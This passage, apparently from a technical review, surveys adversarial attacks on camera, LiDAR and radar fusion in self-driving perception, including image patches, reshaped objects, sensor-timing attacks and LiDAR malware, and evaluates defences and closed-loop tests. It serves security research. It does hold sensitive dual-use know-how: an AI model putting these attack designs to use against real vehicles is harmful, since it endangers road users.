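where $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are fused features that each leave out one input, and $e_4$ uses all three. If the network assigns a high probability to an attack on the camera, the result comes mostly from the two depth maps. Yang and colleagues trained only the comparison and fusion layers on attacked data, which is about 3.3% of the model's parameters.

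The table shows average precision for cars, out of 100. Gated fusion, an earlier method, also learns to adjust the weight of each input, and the researchers trained it on the same kind of attack.

| Fusion method | No attack | Camera image attacked | LiDAR depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fusion | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Gated fusion | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
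| Odd-one-out fusion | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |

In ordinary fusion, two clean inputs did not protect against an attack on the third. For pedestrians, attacking the camera image cut average precision from 81.5 to 10.7. Odd-one-out fusion kept 73.9, close to the 80.1 of a model that never used the camera image. The attacks were adaptive, so this is stronger evidence than the tests with zeros or random noise. However, they used only ten steps, and a more persistent attacker might do better.

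The comparison network identified an attacked camera image 93.5% of the time and clean input 96.2% of the time. A false alarm is fairly harmless, because the detector continues with the other two inputs and the car does not have to stop. But the method needs redundancy between its inputs. On videos of people in kitchens, where the inputs were images, motion and sound, the network identified attacked images only 73.4% of the time. Sound often provides little information about what should be visible.

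The three KITTI inputs are also not fully independent, because the stereo depth map comes from camera images. A real attack on the cameras could therefore corrupt both the colour image and the stereo depth. Two false but consistent inputs would then outnumber the LiDAR input. Yang and colleagues left attacks on several inputs and attacks in the physical world for future work.

Coordinated attacks target this assumption. GuardAI's infrared fallback failed against a patch optimised to fool both detectors, and *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes spoofing camera and LiDAR together so that their data stay consistent. For camera and radar, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that fusion is not inherently robust and recommends explicit reliability estimates, consistency checks and a controlled switch to the other sensor.

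The sensor used for the check can also be compromised. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of malware inside LiDAR units, found that a deployed driving system stopped safely when the point cloud disappeared but passed on manipulated points that looked valid. The researchers therefore treat comparisons between sensors as a secondary defence. They would first secure the sensor, for example by letting it run only signed software, and then have the vehicle verify that the approved software is running.

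### What a second sensor cannot check

Comparing two sensors works only for properties that both measure. LiDAR measures distance and the strength of the reflection, radar measures distance and speed, and a thermal camera measures heat, so none can confirm the colour of a traffic light or the number on a speed-limit sign. If malware recolours a red light green, as in one of the attacks that Lagraa and colleagues simulated, the LiDAR points still match the light's housing, so the geometric check passes.

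The check also weakens with distance. A LiDAR that sends out a pulse every 0.2 degrees horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically gets about 40 points from a pedestrian 30 metres away, but only three or four from one 100 metres away. Software could easily dismiss so few points as noise, especially if the camera shows an empty road.

A second colour camera can check a traffic light if the attacker has tampered with only one camera's data. It helps less if the attacker has changed the scene. A digital map can provide the usual speed limit at a location, but it cannot show whether a traffic light is red.

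## Attack studies on fused perception

Adding LiDAR to a camera-based detector usually makes it harder to fool through the camera, but often not by enough to matter. Several studies have hidden objects from fused detectors by changing only the image, and others have built physical objects that neither the camera nor the LiDAR model detects.

### Image attacks on fused detectors

The best evidence for fusion comes from a comparison of closely matched models. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built all their main models from one 2D object detector, YOLOv4. They converted the LiDAR points into a dense depth map aligned pixel by pixel with the image. An early-fusion model received the image and depth map stacked together. A mid-level model extracted features from each and then joined them (the paper calls this late fusion, although it merges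 features rather than finished detections). They also trained camera-only and LiDAR-only versions.

On clean Waymo recordings, mAP was 0.361 with early fusion, 0.350 with mid-level fusion, 0.322 with the camera alone and 0.238 with LiDAR alone. PGD attacks then targeted one sensor at a time, either across the whole input or only inside the boxes around cars. The fused models generally kept more accuracy than a model that used only the attacked sensor. Early fusion had its clearest advantage when the attack covered the whole image. The Waymo test set had only 202 frames, but a repeat on KITTI gave mostly the same results.

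Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about AVOD, a 3D detector that merges camera and LiDAR features. Their attack lowers the confidence of the highest-scoring box until the box disappears, then moves to the next, while a penalty keeps the change to the image small. It hid 94.2% of vehicles and 97.1% of pedestrians and cyclists on KITTI. A variant made AVOD report nonexistent vehicles in 89.1% of attempts, even though the researchers had excluded candidate boxes that contained no LiDAR points. A single patch computed to hide many different vehicles worked 64% of the time, while patches of random noise never worked.

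Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, attacked six newer camera-LiDAR models and one camera-only model, BEVFormer, on nuScenes. They began by finding out which parts of the image an attacker could exploit. For this they optimised a perturbation together with a mask $M$ that controls how strongly it applies at each place, minimising

$$L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda L_{\text{mask}}.$$

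The first term falls as the detector's confidence scores fall, and the second falls as the mask shrinks. The mask therefore stays large only where changes to the image lower those scores the most. For four of the fusion models, these areas were mainly the vehicles and pedestrians. For the two models called BEVFusion, developed separately at MIT and Peking University (PKU), they covered the whole scene, including empty road.

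The researchers then computed two patches for each model, one for the road surface and one for the back of a target vehicle. The table shows the mAP for the scene with and without the road patch, and the detector's confidence in the target vehicle with and without the vehicle patch.

| Model | mAP, clean | mAP, road patch | Confidence, clean | Confidence, vehicle patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
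| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The road patch severely impaired the two BEVFusion models but no others. With BEVFusion-PKU, average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242, although no pedestrian carried a pattern. In a separate test of distance, the effect had almost vanished by ten metres.

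The vehicle patch worked against every model. Average confidence fell by 78.6% across the fusion models and by 90.0% for the camera-only BEVFormer, so LiDAR helped a little, but not enough. The researchers counted a detection as valid only if its confidence was above 0.3, and every average in the last column is below that.

Both tests were narrow. The researchers made the road patch from the first half of a recording in which the car stood at a traffic light, and tested it on the second half. The vehicle patch targeted one vehicle in one recording. In a physical trial with a printed road patch and three volunteers as pedestrians, average detection confidence for the pedestrians fell from 0.67 to 0.22. The LiDAR data in that trial came from an older recording of a similar scene, so the trial physically tested the attack only on the camera.

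### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Wang and colleagues compared a fused model with a camera-only one under the same attack, while Park and colleagues had no camera-only model and asked whether an attack on AVOD could succeed at all. The two results need not conflict, because a fused detector can be harder to fool than a camera-only one and still fail nearly every time.

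The tests also measured different things. The YOLOv4 tests capped the change to each pixel and recorded how much accuracy remained at each cap. The attack on AVOD penalised large changes but set no fixed cap, so its 94% success rate mostly shows that a suitable perturbation exists. The size of the perturbation needed would indicate robustness. Creating a false object took more than four times as much distortion per pixel as hiding a real one, but without a camera-only version of AVOD for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether LiDAR increased the distortion needed for either attack.

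Park and colleagues blame the architecture, arguing that the YOLOv4 models were assembled from existing parts rather than designed for fusion, and they point to AVOD's higher accuracy. This explanation is only partly convincing, because Wang and colleagues also attacked AVOD and found both of its inputs very vulnerable, LiDAR even more than the camera. The two groups largely agree on AVOD. The favourable evidence comes from the YOLOv4 models, which convert LiDAR into a depth map and so smooth out some of the attacker's changes, whereas AVOD uses a view from above that preserves them.

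Fusion looks worse when compared with a LiDAR-only baseline. In the nuScenes figures that Cheng and colleagues collected, BEVFusion-PKU scores an mAP of 0.227 with cameras alone, 0.649 with LiDAR alone and 0.679 with both. A flat print on the road hardly changes the shape that LiDAR measures, so the LiDAR-only version should keep nearly all its accuracy under the attack that made the fused version lose more than half. Adding cameras raises the mAP by 0.03 but exposes the detector to attacks on the camera images. Cars need cameras for traffic lights and signs, but a designer could keep a separate LiDAR detector that the images cannot influence.

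### How corrupted image features spread

Cheng and colleagues use a single layer to illustrate how a corrupted image affects mid-level fusion. If $a_j$ are the image features, $b_k$ the LiDAR features, and $w_{ij}$ and $v_{ik}$ the learned weights, a fused feature is

$$c_i = \sum_j w_{ij}a_j + \sum_k v_{ik}b_k.$$

An attack that changes the image feature $a_1$ by $\Delta$ turns this into

$$c_i' = c_i + w_{i1}\Delta.$$

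Every fused feature that gives $a_1$ any weight is now wrong, although the LiDAR features are still correct. Later layers receive only the mixture, so they cannot simply subtract the error.

A fusion model that gives the camera little weight can still be fooled through it. Park and colleagues took 600 images and 600 LiDAR scans and ran AVOD on every pairing. AVOD still placed 91% of the boxes in positions that matched the LiDAR data, even though nearly every image showed a different street from the scan. It evidently relies mainly on LiDAR, yet an optimised image could make it miss almost any vehicle.

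A sensor's importance in normal driving is a poor guide to the damage an attacker can do through it. Suppose that, in a simplified detector, the score for a car is 0.8 times a LiDAR feature plus 0.2 times an image feature. Each feature is normally 1 when a car is present and 0 when it is not, and a score above 0.5 counts as a detection. If a car is present but the camera input is replaced with an ordinary photograph of an empty road, the image feature is 0, the score is 0.8, and the detector still finds the car. But an optimised perturbation can push the image feature outside its normal range, for example to −2, which lowers the score to 0.4 and makes the detector miss the car.

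The network that processes the image also affects how far a patch's effect spreads. Both BEVFusion models use a Swin Transformer, which relates distant parts of an image, so a pattern on the road can influence the features of a pedestrian several metres away. TransFusion, DeepInteraction and UVTR use ResNet, whose small filters respond mainly to nearby pixels. When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet, its sensitive regions shrank towards the objects. They therefore recommend ResNet, but they compared only the sensitivity maps and reported no result for the road patch on the retrained model. Using ResNet would not stop an attack that places the patch on the object itself.

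### Camera and radar compared

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* tested five camera-radar fusion models on faulty sensor data. RADIANT and CRN detect objects in 3D, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate depth. The researchers altered nuScenes data in software, one sensor at a time. They gave the camera images three ordinary blurs, four motion blurs of the kind sound can cause, or the distortion of an added lens. In the radar data, they falsified distances, added ghost points or deleted points. They did not optimise any of these changes to fool the models.

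The table compares the strongest vertical motion blur with the loss of 70% of the radar points. The depth score is the mean absolute error, presumably in metres, so lower is better. The paper gives two sets of camera results for RC-PDA, and the table uses the set with the lower error on clean data.

| Model | Score | Camera: clean | Camera: blurred | Radar: clean | Radar: 70% of points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
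| RADIANT | mAP | 0.363 | 0.272 | 0.380 | 0.370 |
| CRN | mAP | 0.473 | 0.354 | 0.575 | 0.559 |
| RC-PDA | Depth error | 0.83 | 2.28 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Cam&mmWave | Depth error | 2.04 | 10.42 | 2.04 | 2.09 |
| DORN | Depth error | 2.38 | 10.33 | 2.26 | 2.31 |

The clean scores for the camera and radar tests differ for four of the five models, and the paper does not explain why, so only the change within each test is meaningful. CRN lost 25% of its mAP to the blur and 3% to the missing radar points. Cam&mmWave, the one model with the same clean score in both tests, had its error rise by 8.4 in the camera test and by 0.05 in the radar test.

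False radar distances did more harm than missing points, but the effect was still small. With distance errors of 200%, CRN's mAP fell from 0.575 to 0.530. The paper also stresses that mild blur is enough to cause severe failures. It reports that the weakest vertical blur raised depth error by 251% for Cam&mmWave, but the increase was 104% for DORN and 48% for RC-PDA.

The detection scores probably understate how much the attacks impair detection in front of the car. The researchers altered only the front camera, one of six in nuScenes. Under seven of the eight camera attacks, RADIANT's mAP fell to between 0.270 and 0.272, and stronger blur hardly lowered it further. The scores would level off like this if the models missed nearly everything in the front view but still detected objects with the other five cameras.

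All five models use both sensors, so the study has no camera-only baseline and cannot show whether radar made the blur less harmful. The two attacks in the table are also unequal, because heavy blur removes most of the useful detail in an image, while the radar attack leaves three in ten points. Deleting every radar point would have given a rough camera-only baseline and shown how much each model uses radar.

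Even so, the paper's explanation for the imbalance is persuasive. The detection models generally propose objects from the image and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This discards most ghost points, which is why the radar attacks had so little effect. But when blur prevents the image network from proposing a pedestrian, the model may also discard the pedestrian's radar points. Learned confidence weights further reduce the influence of radar. The researchers suggest using earlier frames to decide which sensor is wrong, but they have not tested this.

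### Objects that deceive camera and LiDAR together

The case for fusion as a defence depends on sensors failing independently. If a camera model and a LiDAR model each missed an obstacle in 10% of frames, and their misses were independent, both would miss it in only 1%. An attacker who designs an object to defeat both models makes them miss it in the same frames.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, attacked camera and LiDAR detection together by changing an object's shape, which alters both the LiDAR points and the object's appearance in the image. They targeted detectors from Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. Both systems use late fusion, in which hand-written rules combine the detectors' results. The researchers counted an attack as successful only when both detectors missed the object, because the rules then have no detections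 to combine.

The researchers digitally placed reshaped traffic cones, benches and toy cars in recorded KITTI scenes, using 100 scenes for each object type. Both detectors missed the cone and the bench in every scene, and the toy car in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on which detectors were combined. When they deformed the cone at random by a similar amount, only 8% of attempts succeeded. The attack requires detailed knowledge of the detectors, but objects made for one combination still evaded another about 75% of the time.

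The physical evidence is strongest for LiDAR. A LiDAR model detected a 3D-printed cube in one of 108 frames recorded from a real vehicle, compared with 84 of 99 frames for an ordinary cube. The only physical test of camera and LiDAR together used a miniature cone on a model road, where both detectors missed it at 18 of 20 positions. In a simulator, a car controlled by Apollo hit the reshaped cone in all 100 runs, and its camera and LiDAR detectors missed the cone in every frame. The car stopped for a normal cone in all 100 runs.

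Other researchers put the object on a car's roof to hide the car beneath it. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2021) attacked the fused detector MMF on KITTI and on a larger dataset called XENITH. *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) attacked the fused detector EPNet and the cascaded detector Frustum-PointNet. In a cascaded design, the camera model draws a box around a possible car, and the LiDAR model then searches only the wedge of space behind that box. Both groups rendered the object into recorded data and optimised its shape, colours or both.

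The table shows the share of previously detected cars that each detector missed. The control was an object with random shape and colours for MMF, and a plain grey sphere for the other two.

| Detector | Data | Control object | LiDAR attack | Image attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMF (fused) | KITTI | 5.7% | 8.0% | 26.1% | 32.8% |
| MMF (fused) | XENITH | 5.1% | 9.5% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| EPNet (fused) | KITTI | 5.5% | 5.9% | 48.6% | 63.2% |
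| Frustum-PointNet (cascaded) | KITTI | 24.4% | 34.2% | 42.8% | 55.6% |

Attacking LiDAR alone harmed the fused detectors little more than an unoptimised object did. Most of the damage came through the image. Optimising for both sensors barely raised the success rate against XENITH but raised it by nearly 15 percentage points against EPNet.

Tu and colleagues also attacked a LiDAR-only detector, which missed 31.9% of cars on KITTI and 23.8% on XENITH. They concluded that adding images makes a model more vulnerable. Their XENITH results support this, since the fused detector missed almost twice as many cars as the LiDAR-only one when the attack used both sensors. On KITTI, the two detectors missed about the same share of cars. When the attack used only LiDAR, the fused detector missed far fewer cars than the LiDAR-only one on both datasets.

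Frustum-PointNet can also fail without an attack. A plain sphere on a car's roof cut its average precision for clearly visible cars from 91.2 to 52.8, while EPNet's fell only from 95.9 to 94.7. Abdelfattah and colleagues suggest that the LiDAR part of the model was trained on wedges containing little besides a car, so even a harmless object on the roof disrupted detection. The model also searches the LiDAR data only where the image detector has found a car, so the points on a missed car never reach the second stage.

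Fusion can also create errors that neither sensor would make alone. MMF copies image features to LiDAR points by calculating which pixel each point corresponds to. Two objects 40 metres apart in depth may be adjacent in the image, and a shift of a few pixels then attaches the features of one to the points of the other. This is how the rooftop object produced false cars far from the vehicle that carried it. Part of the shift comes from the network, because each image feature draws on a wide area of pixels. The rest comes from timing. A LiDAR unit scans continuously while a camera captures an image at one instant, so the calculated match is slightly out of date for many points.

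### Sensor streams that fall out of step

The DejaVu attack deliberately misaligns the sensor streams in time. The fusion network then combines a current frame from one sensor with an older one from another, although every frame is genuine.

Small delays matter when objects move quickly. If a LiDAR unit completes ten sweeps a second and the fusion software receives each sweep one sweep late, a car crossing the road at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres during that delay. If the car is 20 metres ahead and the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, the car's LiDAR points land about 69 pixels behind its position in the image. The network may then attach background features to some of the car's points and car features to points on whatever is in front of it.

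Even a perfectly shaped detection may then be in the wrong place. For a car 4.5 metres long, a box that is 1.4 metres out of position along the car's length has an IoU of

$$\frac{4.5 - 1.4}{4.5 + 1.4} \approx 0.53,$$

which is below the 0.7 that the rooftop studies required for a detection. Parked cars are unaffected if the attacked vehicle is also standing still, so the danger depends heavily on speed.

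Image repair cannot correct a delayed frame, because the image has no damage to remove. The frame would also pass ordinary authentication of its contents, since they are real. The receiving computer would need a trustworthy record of when each sensor took its measurement, and would have to reject or compensate for late data. Comparing the sensors could reveal the mismatch on moving objects, but the software would still have to determine which stream was late.

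### Defences for fused models

Adversarial training becomes more complicated with two sensors, because developers must decide which one to attack. In its joint form, it solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_C,\,\delta_L} J(\theta,\; x_C + \delta_C,\; x_L + \delta_L,\; y)\Big],$$

where $x_C$ and $x_L$ are the camera and LiDAR inputs and $\delta_C$ and $\delta_L$ the attacker's limited changes to them. Training against camera attacks alone sets $\delta_L$ to zero.

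Wang and colleagues found that such single-sensor training often backfired. Training on attacks that covered the whole image cut the early-fusion model's mAP on clean Waymo data from 0.361 to 0.200. It also made the model less robust to most of the image attacks used in training, and much less robust to LiDAR attacks. Training on LiDAR attacks tended to weaken resistance to image attacks, though less severely.

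A likely reason is that the model learns to rely on the sensor that stayed clean during training. In the earlier example, training against image attacks might change the weights from 0.8 for LiDAR and 0.2 for the camera to 0.95 and 0.05. With an image feature of −2, the score is then 0.85, so the attack no longer hides the car. But if an attack on LiDAR lowers the LiDAR feature to 0.45, the score is 0.56 with the old weights and 0.48 with the new ones, and only the retrained model misses the car. Part of the measured loss has a simpler cause, because a model that starts at an mAP of 0.200 will score badly under any attack.

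Training on both sensors together avoided much of this harm but brought only modest gains. The early-fusion model resisted attacks on a whole image or point cloud slightly better than before training. When the attack changed only LiDAR points inside the boxes around cars, the original model, which had not been trained against attacks, was still the most robust. Training on attacks limited to those boxes usually produced better models than training on attacks on the full input, even when the test attack covered the full input. Wang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to an unrealistically powerful attacker. One retrained model predicted a box around a car that was so large it would be of little use for steering past the car.

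The other studies tested several defences, with very different results. Each study defines success differently, so the table is useful only for comparing each defence with the undefended model beside it.

| Model and attack | Defence | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVOD, objects hidden through the image | Training on fog, snow and other ordinary damage | 94% | 92% |
| AVOD, same attack | Training and fusion layer designed for noise in one sensor | 94% | 80% |
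| AVOD, same attack | Adversarial training | 94% | 63% |
| MMF, rooftop object on XENITH | JPEG compression | 49.8% | 49.6% |
| MMF, same attack | Adversarial training | 49.8% | 15.0% |
| MMF, same attack | Adversarial training and feature denoising | 49.8% | 10.8% |
| Apollo, reshaped cone | Median smoothing of both inputs | 100% | 66% |
| Apollo LiDAR with YOLOv3, reshaped bench | Retraining the camera model with adversarial objects | 100% | 69% |
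| Apollo LiDAR with YOLOv3, same attack | Adversarial training with two attack steps | 100% | 95% |

The best result came from Tu and colleagues. Generating a fresh rooftop object for every training step would have taken too long, so they kept one object and improved it continually as the model learned. They then added feature denoising to the network that processes the image. At several layers, this replaces each feature $x_i$ with an average over the whole feature map,

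$$y_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j s(x_i, x_j)}\sum_j s(x_i, x_j)\,x_j,$$

where $s$ is larger for features that resemble $x_i$. A disturbance in one place shrinks when the network averages it with similar, undisturbed features elsewhere. The cost in normal driving was small, with average precision on clean data falling from 84.6 to 84.0.

These numbers include both hidden cars and false cars, and the defence worked mainly against the hiding. The share of cars that the rooftop object hid fell from 43.2% to 3.6%, while the share of attacks that created a false car fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%. Tu and colleagues attribute the remaining false cars partly to the mismatch between pixels and LiDAR points, which training on attacked images does not correct. They also warn that the defence may not carry over to other kinds of attack. The model was trained against the same type of object, in the same position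 on a car, as in the later attacks, which is much easier than resisting changes anywhere in the image.

Adversarial training helped far less against the reshaped bench, probably because two attack steps were too few to produce effective objects during training. Cao and colleagues also tried JPEG compression, fewer brightness levels, and rebuilding the input with an autoencoder, much as MagNet's reformer does. None did better than median smoothing. The attacker did not adapt the objects to any of the four filters, so even the 66% success rate probably makes the defence look stronger than it is.

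Cao and colleagues suggest adding cameras and LiDAR units at other positions, since one shape would then have to deceive detectors from several angles. They also mention radar as a possible addition, but note that an object's shape affects radar reflections too. They did not test either idea.

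## Evidence from whole driving systems

Many attacks that defeat a detector barely affect a complete driving system, because later software compensates for missed detections. Other disturbances make a car brake even though they last only a fraction of a second. In published tests, none of the main image restorers and purifiers described so far was part of a system that controlled a vehicle, and GuardAI's two purifiers are too slow to keep up with an ordinary car camera.

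### How later software absorbs or amplifies an error

A tracker links detections from successive frames into objects with a position and a speed. It typically accepts a new object only after several matching detections, and keeps it for up to about three seconds after the detections stop. A pedestrian who disappears from five frames therefore remains on the planner's map of the road.

The same rule can prolong a false detection. If a tracker accepts an object after three detections, a camera at 30 frames per second needs to show a false obstacle for only a tenth of a second, and the tracker could keep it for another three seconds. A car at 30 m/s covers 90 metres in that time. Emergency braking has to react quickly, which leaves little time to check a detection, and the half-second stereo attack described earlier triggered the brakes. Half a second of braking at 8 m/s² reduces a car's speed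 by 14 km/h, which could surprise a driver close behind.

*SlowPerception* (2024) overloads the tracker with so many objects that its results arrive late. Median filters and autoencoders could reduce the load to around 500 tracked objects, still far more than an ordinary street contains. The paper suggests capping the number of tracks, although a tracker at its limit might ignore a real pedestrian.

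Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much error a driving system can tolerate. They printed stop signs carrying published attacks, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and recorded how often four detectors found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then made a simulated car miss the sign at the same rates. The car used a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, and drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

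The five pairings of attack and detector had average success rates of 5% to 71%, but none of them made the car run the stop sign. The averages exaggerate the attacks' effect because they include misses that would happen without an attack. The 71% comes from an attack on YOLOv2, which never detected even an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres. Averaging YOLOv2's misses of the ordinary sign in the same way gives an "attack success rate" of 66%.

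An attack's success matters most at the distances just before the car must brake. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. One attack on YOLOv3 had an average success rate of 53%, but the detector found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker registered it in time for the car to stop. Wang and colleagues then designed an attack that accounted for the braking distance and the sign's apparent size at each distance. It raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points, so a tracker offers much less protection against an attacker who plans for it.

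### Research attacks on cars for sale

The same group at the University of California, Irvine, later tried published attacks on commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used four 2023 and 2024 models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. They computed patches against two public detectors, hoping the patches would also hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars' own software. The two detectors, three attack methods and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations, and they tested each one three times.

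| Attack | Success against other models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car and worked in all three attempts. That car still recognised every speed-limit sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had reported consistent success against one commercial system. The two studies are compatible, because success against one car is weak evidence about others.

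Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory for signs was a major reason for the failures. They placed a sign in front of each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the sign's location. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds, far longer than an ordinary tracker would keep it.

With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attacker who wants to create a false sign needs to succeed only once. If $s_i$ is the chance of hiding the sign at moment $i$, $a_i$ the chance of creating a false one, and the moments are independent, then

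$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_i s_i, \qquad P_{\text{false}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - a_i).$$

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of working at each of five moments, it has a 3% chance of hiding a sign, which requires success at all five, and a 97% chance of creating a false sign, which requires success at only one. By this stricter standard, the success rates of some published attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

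However, memory cannot explain all the failed attacks. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the only car fooled by an attack had it. Many of the patches may not have transferred from the public detectors to the manufacturers' own models.

The test conditions also favoured the cars. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, which gave the camera about 22 seconds to detect the sign, compared with about 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. They judged success by what the car displayed to the driver, so the results do not show how any car would have driven.

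If a driving system remembers the signs it detects, a restorer needs to make a hidden sign legible only briefly, but a single sign that the restorer wrongly adds could stay in memory until the car has passed.

### Sensor faults in Baidu Apollo

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested how sensor faults affect Apollo, a complete driving system that combines cameras and LiDAR. They simulated 16 kinds of camera fault and eight kinds of LiDAR fault, with ordinary causes such as rain, dirt and broken parts rather than attacks.

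For each fault, they generated 100 traffic scenarios and ran each with and without the fault. They counted only violations that did not occur in the fault-free run. A violation could be colliding, obstructing another road user, speeding, running a red light or failing to reach the destination. A genetic algorithm varied details of each fault, such as the length and angle of raindrop streaks, to find the most harmful versions. The table shows selected results, averaged over ten repetitions.

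| Camera fault | Violations per 100 scenarios | LiDAR fault | Violations per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 | Unit turned | 95.0 |
| Colour noise | 33.3 | Unit displaced | 90.6 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
| Covered lens | 25.8 | Rain, snow or mud on the unit | 85.8 |
| Blur | 25.0 | Signals from other LiDAR units | 78.6 |
| Raindrops | 10.2 | Strong light | 65.7 |
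| White-balance shift | 9.4 | Lost laser beams | 60.8 |
| Camera turned | 0.6 | Circuit noise | 51.0 |

Apollo tolerated camera faults much better than LiDAR faults. Seven of the 16 camera faults, including mist and dust, caused fewer than three violations. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo relies on the LiDAR point cloud to avoid obstacles, so it can do so despite a poor image, but it cannot use the camera to correct wrong distances. Turning the camera caused few violations, but this fault simulated a knock on a bumpy road, which would probably shift the view much less than the 20° film described earlier.

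LiDAR did not prevent errors in recognising traffic lights. When a white-balance fault tinted the image red, Apollo mistook green lights for red and stopped. A yellow tint made it mistake yellow lights for green and drive through.

These counts are not crash probabilities, because the algorithm searched for harmful versions of each fault, and a car that stopped and never arrived counted the same as one that hit a pedestrian. The search resembles an attacker's experiments in a simulator, but it was limited to realistic faults and did not use the perception model's gradients, so an optimised camera attack could do more damage.

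The researchers also recreated some of the violations on a real vehicle running Apollo, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users. On average, 60% of the selected cases recurred with a partly covered lens, 62% with confetti on the lens, and 80% to 82% with a misaligned LiDAR. The highest rate, 92%, came from strong light that disturbed the camera and LiDAR together, so neither was a good backup for the other.

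### Closed-loop tests of defences

The Apollo study tested the fusion already built into a driving system. The evidence for added defences is weaker. DriveGuard, RESBev and LightPure improved scores on images or maps of the surroundings. The AD² study measured crashes in driving systems but did not connect its detector to those systems. None of these tests shows whether the defence would have prevented a collision.

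*AD²* distinguishes these tests from another open-loop method, which runs a complete driving system on recorded data and compares its decisions with an expert's route. This method still cannot show how errors accumulate, because each recorded frame comes from the expert's position, whatever the system decides. On the road, a car that steers one degree off course at 30 m/s is half a metre to the side after one second, and its camera then records a different view. *Adv3D* (2023), a study of object shapes that endanger LiDAR-based driving systems, also notes that open-loop results may not carry over to closed-loop driving.

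*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) combines closed-loop attacks in the CARLA simulator with a defence, but the attacks target perception data that vehicles share with each other. False data made a car brake hard on a clear road in one case and collide with an obstacle in another. The defence, PoseGuard, lowered the attack's success rate, though the paper calls it "not an assured cure".

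A closed-loop test of an image restorer would also need many drives without an attack, because a restorer that slightly alters every clean frame could cause unnecessary braking on ordinary trips. That harm might outweigh the restorer's benefit against rare attacks.

### Can the purifiers keep up with a camera?

Pikoulis and colleagues report that LightPure processes 17.03 frames per second, which they call real-time, but they don't name the hardware in their text. *RMT-PPAD* (2025), which presents a perception model for driving, uses a stricter real-time standard of 30 frames per second because most cameras run at that rate.

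A filter that processes one frame at a time, at 17.03 frames per second, takes about 59 milliseconds per frame. A car at 30 m/s travels 1.8 metres in that time. If the car would have stopped just short of an obstacle by braking at 8 m/s² without the delay, it would hit the obstacle at about 19 km/h with it.

The camera also delivers frames faster than LightPure can process them. If the software queued every frame, the latest purified image would be more than four seconds old after ten seconds of driving. The software must therefore skip frames and always process the newest one. That frame may already have waited up to 33 milliseconds, so the purified image is 59 to 92 milliseconds old when it reaches the perception model. Two copies of LightPure working on alternate frames could keep up with the camera, but they would still delay each image by 59 milliseconds.

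VisionGuard, GuardAI's diffusion purifier, is much slower. The table gives frames per second on the Jetson Xavier NX, a small computer for robots and drones, and on the A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

| Purifier | 32×32-pixel images, Jetson | High-resolution face images, Jetson | High-resolution face images, A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion purifier | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| VisionGuard | 5.14 | 0.13 | 2.94 |
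| Smaller VisionGuard | 8.11 | 0.32 | 5.11 |

*Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems* (Savva, Demirel and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as up to 60 times faster than standard diffusion purification, which took more than three minutes per face image on the Jetson. Even the smaller VisionGuard takes about 3.1 seconds, which is far too slow for a car's camera stream because a car at 30 m/s travels 94 metres in that time.

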